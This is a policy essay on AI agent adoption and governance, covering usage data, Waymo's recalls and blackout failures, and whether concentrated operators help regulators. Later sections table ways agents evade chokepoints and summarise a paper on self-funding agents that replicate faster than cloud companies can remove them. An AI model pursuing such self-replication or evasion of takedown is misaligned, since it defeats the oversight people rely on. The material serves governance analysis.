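Software engineers were running agents before OpenClaw's users were. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concluded that they were the first to use agents at scale. Many software engineers work for companies, and it can be hard to say who in a company adopted an agent. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes both top-down automation and bottom-up experimentation. An employee who tries a coding agent alone and then persuades the company to buy it for everyone starts as an individual user and ends up as part of a business customer.

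OpenClaw's users choose their own models. Users quoted by Ma and colleagues mention Anthropic's Sonnet, the open-weight models Qwen and Gemma, and servers rented from Amazon and the hosting company Contabo. The quotations don't show how common each choice is, but *OpenJarvis* reported that programs like OpenClaw send nearly every query to the cloud. Model companies compete for these users. When Anthropic barred OpenClaw from using Claude subscription logins, OpenAI employees pointed out that OpenClaw users were welcome on OpenAI's plans, according to Latent Space.

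### Paying for an agent that waits

Ma and colleagues collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from January 31 to April 26, 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or one of its earlier names. A language model picked out about 187,000 in which people described their own experience. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then labelled what each writer cared about most, which part of the agent was involved, and whether the writer got what they wanted. Of these, 73,093 had usable labels.

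Money or other resources were the main concern in about 23 percent of these posts. Writers got what they wanted in 55 percent of all posts, but in only 35 percent of those about the agent's resource use and charges, the lowest rate for any of the 18 parts of the agent. They were happier with the agent's work, with 68 percent of posts that reported whether it had done its task being positive, compared with 29 percent of those about the effort of supervising it.

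People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of users, and one person may have written many of the posts. The researchers checked the labels on the same 400 posts they had used to develop the categories, so their reported accuracy of 90 to 99 percent is probably a little high. However, they are academics studying someone else's free program, so they have less at stake in the results than a company that sells agents.

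Many of the complaints were about charges for work nobody had requested. One user found their agent calling Sonnet 48 times a day just to check whether anything was on its schedule. If each check sent the model 20,000 tokens of instructions and history at $3 per million tokens, with no discount for repeated text, the checks would cost about $86 a month. Someone who gives the agent one task a day would pay $2.88 per task for these checks, while someone who gives it a hundred would pay about 3 cents.

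Paying by the token is meant to spare light users the cost of idle time, but an agent that keeps checking for work uses tokens even when there is none, which brings back a fixed cost. Users can reduce this cost by having the agent check less often, or by leaving the checking to an ordinary calendar program that doesn't need a language model. The advantage this cost gives heavy users is therefore more a result of how people set up their agents than a lasting one.

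### Perplexity's comparison of an agent with a search

Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a search product that answers questions and an agent called Computer that carries out whole tasks. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using cases in which the same person sent almost the same opening request to both. Without this matching, Computer might have seemed to do more work only because people gave it harder jobs. The comparison used 10,000 pairs of sessions from 8,357 people, according to PPC Land, and covered Computer's first three months, from February 27 to May 27, 2026.

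Computer worked autonomously for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. The ratio was about 40 to one at the median, so a few very long tasks don't explain the difference. In a blog post with the same title, Yang reports that Computer paused to ask the user something in 38 percent of sessions and asked for approval in 24 percent. Users stopped Computer in 3.7 percent of sessions and Search in 3.4 percent.

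The study also estimated that Computer reduced the time to complete a task from 269 minutes to 36. The 36 minutes seem to consist of 26 minutes of machine time and ten minutes that the researchers assumed for human supervision. For the 269 minutes, the researchers estimated how long an experienced person would need to perform the same steps as Computer, other than searches. An agent that took unnecessary steps would therefore appear to save more time. But Computer would still have been faster even if the researchers had overestimated the human times sevenfold.

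None of this shows whether firms or individuals deployed agents first. The study compares sessions by the same person, and someone preparing a sales report might be using their own account or their employer's. Yang describes the users as early adopters who tend to be comfortable with AI, and leaves the effects on firms to later research. PPC Land points out that Perplexity co-authored this study of its own product, so the company has an interest in the result.

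Yang observes that agents reduce the effort each step takes but add a fixed amount of effort for describing the task and checking the result. Because every task requires this added effort, agents help more with long tasks than short ones, however many tasks the customer has. A person with one long task a month can gain as much from it as a company gains from each of a thousand, unless the company can reuse its instructions or automate the checking.

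### Who pays for most of the work

Some of the best evidence on volume comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. Anthropic wants to impress investors, but it can face legal claims over false statements in the filing. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, summarises the accounts. In the first half of 2026, customers who paid by usage brought in $13.06 billion, or 80 percent of revenue, and subscriptions $3.22 billion.

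Individuals' subscriptions account for less than a fifth of revenue, because the subscription figure also includes plans for teams and large companies. Some individuals also pay by the token, but most usage-based revenue presumably comes from businesses.

Revenue is only a rough guide to the amount of work, since heavy subscribers get more computing per dollar. If a dollar spent on subscriptions bought, on average, more than four times as much work as a dollar spent on usage-based billing, subscribers would account for most of the work while providing only 20 percent of the revenue. That seems unlikely because many subscribers are light users, but it is consistent with the revenue figures. Those figures also combine agents with ordinary chatbots.

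The number of customers who had spent more than $100,000 in the previous twelve months rose from about 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in September 2026. The top five customers accounted for around a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of them may be companies that sell agents to others, as GitHub does. Spending is also a poor measure of a customer's size, because a ten-person software firm can use more tokens than a hospital with thousands of staff. The figures show that businesses buy more than individuals do, but not that large firms adopted agents before small ones.

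Use also varies greatly among business customers' employees. In the third quarter of 2026, employers paid an average of less than $75 a month for each person on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who didn't use its coding agent, Claude Code. They paid about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500, for those in the top 5 percent of Claude Code users. At the rate of 70 cents an hour in Anthropic's pricing example, $1,500 would pay for about 2,100 hours of coding a month, or three agents working day and night. Even if the true hourly cost is several times higher, these employees use agents as heavily as a small operator might.

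Anthropic's usage data also suggest that businesses do more of the agent work. In its June Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified about 35 percent of weekday conversations in its chat app and in Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, as personal. The share rose to just under half at weekends. The personal share was lower in Claude Code and in the API, which Anthropic says mostly reflects business use.

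Businesses were also more likely to hand over a whole task. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* classified 77 percent of business uses of the API as automated, meaning that Claude did the task with little human input, compared with about half of uses in the chat app. Anthropic's figure for the chat app fell to 45 percent for November 2025. The API's share had also fallen sharply by February 2026, although PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified. Automated use doesn't always involve an agent. A program that asks Claude to sort a million emails one at a time is fully automated, but each request is a single step.

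### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, found that Claude Code usually worked only briefly on its own. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, counting from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Only one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in January, but that cutoff had nearly doubled since the previous autumn. These times aren't comparable with Perplexity's 26 minutes, which covers a whole session.

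People who used Claude Code more also gave it more freedom. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. This resembles the operator argument on the scale of one person. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting to begin with. Experienced users also kept paying attention, interrupting Claude in 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users.

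For business use, the same study examined 998,481 actions that agents took through the API, such as running code or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex. Anthropic had Claude make these judgments. Anthropic could not link separate requests into sessions or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later, so the study doesn't show how long businesses let agents run unsupervised.

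Claude also scored the agents' independence from 1 to 10. Routine checks of whether a system was working properly averaged 8.0, one of the highest scores. An agent that runs a check, finds nothing wrong and waits for the next one is very autonomous by this measure, even though it does little.

How much autonomy people give AI also depends on the product they choose. The June Economic Index found that when people wrote blog posts and articles with Claude, the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session needed a single instruction. An individual can switch to Claude Code as easily as a company can.

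Individuals can also run agents for hours. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five agents each chose a research question and wrote a paper about it, working for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before they finished a first draft. The human entered an API key, opened the terminal and did nothing else during the runs, while a second agent restarted the work whenever it stopped. Usage limits caused 12 of those stops, and one agent spent as much as 6.3 hours waiting. The set-up did not require a large organisation, although somebody had to build the system that restarted the agents.

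Long runs are still different from constant use. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, or 12 percent of the week. That is far more than an hour a day but well below the 45 percent at which the hypothetical customer would do better to own a machine than rent one.

### A model company as its own heaviest user

The most intensive use on record is at Anthropic. By August 2026, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). For an employee with a 40-hour week, that comes to 240 agent-hours. A week has 168 hours, so each employee has, on average, more than one agent working at any moment, including nights and weekends.

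The need for supervision now limits how much these agents can do. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In response, employees have built tools that make the agents' work easier to follow. Because colleagues can share these tools, this supports the argument that heavily used operators will deploy autonomous agents first. It would not support that argument if a software company sold the same tools to everyone else.

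Anthropic is an unusual case because its employees know the models better than almost anyone, it doesn't pay retail prices for tokens, and it gains commercially if readers believe other companies will soon work the same way. Its agent use is better evidence of what a company with expert staff and cheap access to models can do than of what a typical business does.

### Who fills each role

Most of these agents have several companies behind them.

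| Agent | Capacity owner | Model provider | Seller of the service | Who sets it to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with a cloud model | A cloud or model company | Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer | The company that sells access to the model | The user |
| OpenClaw with a local model | The user | Whoever released the model | Nobody | The user |
| Perplexity's Computer | Perplexity or its suppliers | Perplexity or its suppliers | Perplexity | The user, perhaps for an employer |
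| Claude bought through a cloud company | The cloud company or Anthropic | Anthropic | The cloud company | The customer, usually a business |
| Anthropic's internal agents | Anthropic or its cloud suppliers | Anthropic | Nobody | Anthropic's employees |

A few cloud companies account for a growing share of sales. The marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Meanwhile, the number of people and organisations giving the instructions has grown.

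For software agents, the operator argument has mostly been right about who owns the chips but wrong about who directs the agents. Individuals adopted personal agents early, businesses buy most of the work agents do, and both can let an agent run unattended for hours. But nearly all of them rent capacity from a few companies. Robotaxis are different because Waymo usually owns the capacity and also directs it.

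This judgment relies heavily on one company's data, and OpenAI's or Google's customers may behave differently. Agents that run entirely on home computers don't appear in any provider's records, so individuals' share of the work is probably somewhat larger than these figures suggest. The model companies may have been first by all three measures, since they can use a new model before anyone else can buy it. Anthropic's figures are consistent with that, but they compare its agents with its own employees, not with other companies' agents.

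## The case that concentration helps regulators and auditors

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles changed two of Waymo's permits, which forced the company's fleet of more than 2,100 driverless cars to stay off the state's freeways. The agency only had to instruct one company. If 2,100 people had each owned one of the cars and decided where to send it, the agency would have had to reach all of them, or make a rule and leave the highway patrol to enforce it.

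This argument holds whether or not heavy use led to one company controlling the cars. It is strongest where one company fills several roles, as Waymo does, and weaker for software agents, which take instructions from many people and businesses.

### Fewer parties to license and inspect

An agency with ten teams that each need two weeks for an audit can complete 260 audits a year, more than enough to inspect half a dozen model developers. But it would need 46 years to audit each of the 11,900 customers that spent more than $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026.

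Few companies have been allowed to operate robotaxis in California. According to a California State Assembly analysis, 36 companies have a permit to test self-driving cars with a driver aboard, and six have received one for testing without a driver. Only three have ever received a permit to deploy cars without a human driver, and one of them, Cruise, has since lost it.

A permit also lets the regulator restrict a company without banning it. Under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the agency can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather it drives in. Companies must also respond promptly when officials send an emergency message telling vehicles to leave an area, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous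 Vehicles* (2026). A fire department can clear a street this way only if whoever receives the message can move all the cars.

Central records make rare faults easier to find. If a driving system makes a certain mistake once in 100,000 trips, a person who takes two trips a day in their own car will see it about once in 137 years. A fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week will see it about five times a week. California's new rules require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, along with the miles they drive, so that the state agency can look for such patterns too.

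Once somebody finds a fault, one software update can reach every car. Whoever controls the software has this advantage, even without owning the cars. Tesla, for example, sends updates to its customers' cars over the internet, although the customers can put off installing them. A company that owns its fleet doesn't have to wait for customers to install updates.

### Proposals for chips, cloud companies and agents

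Researchers have proposed similar controls for AI in general, often starting with chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, chips can be counted, sellers can refuse to supply them, and very few companies make the most advanced ones. Governments could use computing power to see who is developing powerful AI, influence who gets the resources for it, and enforce rules. They warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy and centralise power, and suggest, among other safeguards, leaving small-scale computing alone, which would also exempt most personal agents.

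*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, proposes that cloud companies secure the models and machines in their care, keep records that governments can use, verify what their customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules. The paper argues that a cloud company can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computation the customer has used, without reading the customer's data. It can do this mostly with information it already has. This is the paper's answer to customers who may object that these duties amount to spying on them.

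Regulators can learn little about agents from those two facts. The paper's case study is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order set its general reporting threshold for training at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about what a current data-centre chip can do, would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold. A rule aimed at the largest training runs would therefore miss an agent on a single rented chip, whatever the agent was doing. To help oversee agents, a cloud company would have to check who its customers are, which helps investigators after something goes wrong but doesn't reveal a harmful task in advance.

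Chan, Ezell and colleagues deal with agents directly in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They discuss three measures:

- identifiers, which tell a website or another person that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly whose it is
- real-time monitoring, in which software flags bad behaviour as it happens and may stop it
- activity logs, which let investigators reconstruct what an agent did

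A company that hosts agents for its customers can do all of this itself. When users run their own agents, the paper suggests relying on the companies that supply computing or tools, which could make identification or logging a condition of service. For example, a bank could refuse payments from agents without an identifier. The bank wouldn't need to know which computer the agent runs on, so this measure could work even where there is no central operator. Such conditions would also let banks and cloud companies collect a great deal of information about ordinary people, a risk the paper identifies.

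Heim is an author of all three papers, so they should count more as one line of research than as three independent endorsements. They also describe what could be done but offer little evidence of how well it works in practice.

Gardhouse and colleagues give a reason to prefer continuous records to occasional inspections. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. An inspector who visited only Anthropic would have missed this. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that regulators who monitor agents only intermittently lack the tools to oversee them and step in when necessary. European law is unlikely to provide those tools soon. The AI Act doesn't class every agent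 as high-risk, and the EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

### Waymo's freeway service in 2026

Waymo's trouble on freeways tested most of these mechanisms on a real fleet. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told the federal safety regulator that its cars in Phoenix had driven past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones six times on April 11 and 19. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until staff had put in place better ways to track and respond to closures.

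On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. The pause covered Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

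Waymo's Safety Board decided on June 8 to recall the driving system in 3,871 vehicles. The company began installing new software on June 16, and by June 29 every car that could drive without a human had the update. Because Waymo owned all the vehicles, it had no other owners or dealers to notify. NHTSA, the federal regulator, was slightly behind, writing on June 17 that the remedy was still under development. Waymo began to resume freeway service on June 25, though the article on the California order puts the return to freeways in late July. Both dates may be right, since Waymo resumed service in stages and Hubbard described freeway service as only partly restored over the summer.

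The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. But Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Shortly before the DMV acted, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Separately, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

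The DMV's order took effect on November 11, but the public didn't learn of it until November 17 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the later incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions in response to the May 18 incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

The order barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on California's freeways, with no end date. It did not affect the rest of the service. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are likely to meet.

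Waymo also chose to stop freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority, saying it wanted to evaluate its performance. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The April and May restrictions had also been Waymo's own decisions, but in the autumn the regulator acted first.

Waymo then filed two more recalls on November 19, and Rivers reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy yet, so the cars stay off freeways. The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished installing the software for that recall on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed, according to Claims Journal's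 *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### Control without a lasting repair

These events support the claim that concentration makes agents easy to stop. In May, Waymo took its cars off freeways in several cities the day after the incidents. In November, a California agency with no power in Arizona or Florida prompted a pause that protected road workers in those states too. That happened because one company ran all the cars and was willing to act on California's problem elsewhere. A less cautious company could have kept running the same software on freeways in Phoenix.

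The record on repair is much worse. Measures taken after the April incidents did not prevent those in May, and the June software did not prevent those in October and November. The causes may have differed. In April the cars missed signs for planned closures, while in May they passed between cones, partly to avoid other hazards. An update can reach the whole fleet in two weeks and still fix only the version of the problem that engineers have already seen.

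The June update may have helped. The fleet had grown, so eleven incidents in 40 days might be a lower rate per freeway mile than in the spring, but nobody can check that without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove. The DMV judged that the remaining risk was too high either way.

The freeway problem was also unusually easy to contain, because a taxi service can stop using freeways and keep most of its business, though with longer trips. Waymo could respond to flooded roads in a similar way. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps across the affected fleet by April 20 while it worked on a permanent fix.

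School buses are a harder case, because a city robotaxi can't avoid them unless it stays off the road whenever children travel to or from school. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars had stopped for school buses and then set off again while the buses' lights were still flashing. Waymo had updated the software on all the affected cars by the time it filed the report in December 2025. In November 2026, Claims Journal reported that federal investigators were asking whether the update had failed, since most of the violations they were examining happened after it. The regulator has only one company to question and one fleet to correct, yet the cars have apparently kept passing school buses for months.

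Concentration gives a regulator control over whether and where agents operate, but much less control over how well they behave, which depends on whether the company understands the fault. A regulator with the power to restrict a service should keep the restriction until the company has shown that the repair works, as the DMV's November order does. In June, Waymo returned to the freeways nine days after it began installing the fix.

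### Halting and auditing software agents

Companies can stop software faster than they can stop cars. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. At 45 tokens a second, an agent that writes 500 tokens at each step would complete about three more steps in that time. This is fast enough to interrupt a long task, but halting the agent does not take back an email or payment it has already sent.

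The 35 seconds are measured from when the order is given. Before that, somebody must notice the problem and decide to act, which took up to six weeks from the first incident for Waymo's cars in the autumn. OpenAI also controls the switch, so a government that wanted to use it would have to call the company, unless a law or contract gave officials the right to issue the order themselves.

A model provider can stop agents that run on machines it doesn't control. A personal-agent program on a home computer can't choose its next step without a model, so if it relies on one in the cloud, the provider can halt it by refusing its requests. But the halt lasts only until the user connects the agent to another provider, which may take a few minutes. When Claude subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw, its users could switch providers in this way.

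Agreements among providers could make switching providers less useful, and such agreements are easier to reach when there are few providers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The White House could hardly have negotiated this agreement with thousands of firms in a few months.

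The commitments are voluntary, and a company that ignored them would risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure rather than a fine. The companies are also supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor who starts in December may have to decide what to look for or let the client decide.

Five of the six companies on the list develop models, and the sixth, Nvidia, makes chips. The list also omits Amazon and Microsoft, even though they own much of the computing capacity that agents run on and sell other companies' models to their own customers. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Claude through Copilot. An audit of Anthropic could examine how Claude behaves and how the company handles misuse, but it wouldn't show what a Copilot customer had allowed Claude to do.

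### How agents escape a chokepoint

Opponents of relying on chokepoints point out that people who want to avoid them often can. But each workaround removes an agent's dependence on some companies and leaves it dependent on others.

| Way around | Which role it escapes | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on a home computer | Outside capacity owner, model provider and seller | Banks, websites and other services the agent uses |
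| Open-weight model on rented chips | Model provider | The cloud company |
| Resold access to a closed model | The customer is hidden from the model provider | The reseller, or the provider by closing its account |
| Capacity spread over many companies and countries | No capacity owner sees the whole | The model provider, if the model is closed |
| Self-funding agent | The person who set it to work | Its host and model provider, at least at first |

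Open-weight models weaken the controls most. The developer can't see what people do with a downloaded copy or withdraw it, and if someone finds a dangerous fault, a new version fixes it only for users who choose to install it. Some control remains because anyone who wants to run a thousand capable agents will probably have to rent chips, and then a cloud company's customer checks apply.

Resale can be legal, as it is on the big cloud companies' marketplaces, and a contract can require a seller to check its customers or pass on signs of misuse. But when a customer sells access without permission, the model provider sees one account with a valid name and payment card, even though hundreds of strangers may be using it. The provider can cut them all off by closing the account, but it won't know who they were, and they can buy access from someone else.

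Spreading work over several cloud companies takes more effort than using one, but it can help a firm avoid oversight. Suppose a rule made cloud companies report any customer with 500 or more chips. A firm that needed 1,000 could rent 100 from each of ten companies, and none would have to report it. This would barely affect the agents' work, since a thousand agents on separate tasks have little need to communicate. Ord expects such dispersed inference to be harder to monitor. Companies in different countries also answer to different governments, and Heim and colleagues regard international cooperation as essential to their scheme. Even within the European Union, Gardhouse and colleagues find that agents complicate the division of enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and that this may delay intervention.

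An agent could in principle operate without a human customer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that earn money, pay for their own computing and keep running after their creators lose interest. It sets out four levels. Agents at the first level use tools but depend on a sponsor, who can stop them by ending the program or withdrawing its credentials. An agent at the second level earns at least as much as it spends on inference, tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. It no longer depends on a sponsor, but it still depends on a particular host or account, and shutting that down can stop the agent however much money it has.

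At the third level, the agent copies itself to new machines, and closing one account no longer ends it. Qu and colleagues give the condition for survival as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

which means that new copies start faster than cloud companies remove old ones. Agents at the fourth level also rewrite their own methods when platforms change their defences.

The condition shows how quickly customer checks have to work. Suppose an agent earns $200 a week, spends $150 of it on running costs, and needs $200 to start a copy, so it can afford one every four weeks. If cloud companies find and remove a typical copy in less than four weeks, the agents die out, even though some copies survive much longer. If running costs fall by half, the agent can afford a copy about every 11 days, and cloud companies have to remove a typical copy in less time than that. Cheap computing, which lets individuals use agents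 sooner, would therefore make this kind of agent harder to remove.

The $200 comes from one of the paper's examples, an agent that reportedly earned about that much in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They cite a test in which leading agents completed only 2.5 percent of realistic freelance projects, but that result dates from 2025 and is weak evidence of what current models could earn.

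Such agents would also have trouble paying their bills without a legal identity. The paper predicts that they will use cryptocurrency, which some sellers of computing and model access already accept. Requiring cloud companies and model sellers to identify their customers would close off part of that market, but only in countries that enforced the rule. Qu and colleagues expect the first self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developers or send them part of the profits, because developers will want to be paid. Investigators who can't find the machine might still be able to trace those payments to the developer.

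## The case that concentration creates single points of failure

Suppose a city has ten delivery services run by AI agents, and each has a 1 percent chance of breaking down on any given day. If they run on separate systems, at least one is down about every tenth day, but customers can nearly always use the others. If all ten rely on the same provider, and it breaks down on 1 percent of days, outages happen on only one day in 100, but each one stops all ten services.

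| Arrangement | Average downtime per service | Days with at least one service down | Days with all ten down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | 3.7 days a year | 35 a year | Practically never |
| Separate systems, but a tenth of failures have a shared cause | 3.7 days a year | 32 a year | About one every three years |
| One shared provider | 3.7 days a year | 3.7 a year | 3.7 a year |

Average downtime is the same in every row, so a customer who looks only at a provider's reliability figures won't see the difference. The middle row matters because services that look separate often share something, such as the city's power supply or a phone network.

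Sharing a provider can help when a task needs several services at once. A task that needs all ten services succeeds on 99 percent of days if they share a provider and on 90 percent if they don't. An agent that books a trip, for example, needs a model, a host, an airline's website and a payment service, so its user is better off if their outages fall on the same day. Shared failures are a danger to people who would otherwise switch to another service, and to police and tow-truck crews, who can deal with a few stranded machines but not hundreds.

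### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends remote assistance a request to confirm that it can go, then waits at the intersection until somebody answers.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the CPUC that 829 of its cars spent some time in the area affected by the outage between noon and 11 PM that day. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of stops a car couldn't end without outside help. In over 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo noted that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge.

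That is an average of just under two stops per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stops. The same article gives Waymo's count of manual retrievals as 62, which fits the filing.

The cars managed well at first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. According to the filing, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level at about 5 PM, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and resumed it in most places the next day.

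The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The first serious one came at 2:20 PM, when firefighters reached the burning substation and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it so that other crews could get in. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 PM got stuck behind another Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 PM about a car that was keeping a fire truck from a fire.

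Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves, and the city documented at least four. The city thinks its records miss many incidents because its staff were too busy to write them down. It also concedes that it can't easily separate the harm the cars did from the harm the blackout did.

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension ended new rides but didn't clear the cars already stopped in the road, and cars returning to the depot presumably still had to cross intersections where the signals were out.

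Waymo's telephone line for emergency workers was overloaded as well. Between about 3 and 8 PM, the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. If ten companies had each owned a tenth of the cars, one company's busy line would have held up only that tenth, though dispatchers would have had ten numbers to keep track of.

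### How a queue for help stops a fleet

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the software in Waymo's cars had apparently not failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once.

Suppose a blackout leaves 800 cars needing help ten minutes after each answer they get, and the staff can answer 600 requests an hour, or ten a minute. If m cars are moving, they produce m/10 requests a minute. The queue stops growing when requests arrive as fast as staff answer them:

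m/10 = 10, so m = 100

About 100 cars are then moving and 700 are waiting. Each car drives for ten minutes and waits for 70. The fleet reaches this state quickly. If all 800 cars start out moving and each needs help at random times, after ten minutes of driving on average, more than half are waiting after ten minutes and about 665 after half an hour.

| Situation | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
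|---|---|---|---|
| 800 cars, 600 answers an hour | 100 | 700 | 70 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 200 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| Half the cars parked | 100 | 300 | 30 minutes |
| 700 cars parked | 100 | 0 | None |
| Cars need help every 80 minutes instead of every ten | 800 | 0 | None |

Doubling the staff still leaves three quarters of the fleet stopped in the road, while parking 700 cars clears the streets. Parking them doesn't reduce the number of cars moving, because the staff could only keep 100 going anyway. In the example, an operator loses nothing by withdrawing most of its fleet as soon as the queue starts to build. This supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended service when the trouble began. However, parking takes time, and a car may need help on the way to a parking space.

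The San Francisco incident was much milder than this, since the average car made two long stops in eleven hours. But Waymo has not said how long the stops lasted. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo's representatives declined at a hearing in March 2026 to tell the city how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

The shared staff who couldn't keep up also help make robotaxis affordable. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. At the $25 an hour assumed earlier, they add only 58 cents to the cost of each hour a car runs, but in a blackout all the cars need help at once.

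The 70 agents are in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and they serve every city. This helps in a local emergency, because agents waiting for calls from Phoenix can answer calls from San Francisco. It could also delay responses in Phoenix, though neither Waymo nor the city reports that this happened. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a response team based in the United States could move a stopped car.

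Private owners would have an advantage here. If 800 people were sitting in their own self-driving cars, and each car had a steering wheel, they could each take over and drive across a dark intersection. This wouldn't work if the owner had sent the car off empty or couldn't drive.

### The Wuhan outage

A robotaxi failure in the Chinese city of Wuhan seems to have started inside the operator, unlike the trouble in San Francisco, which started outside Waymo. On the evening of March 31, 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the city. Police received the first reports at 8:57 PM, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said that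 at least 100 cars were affected.

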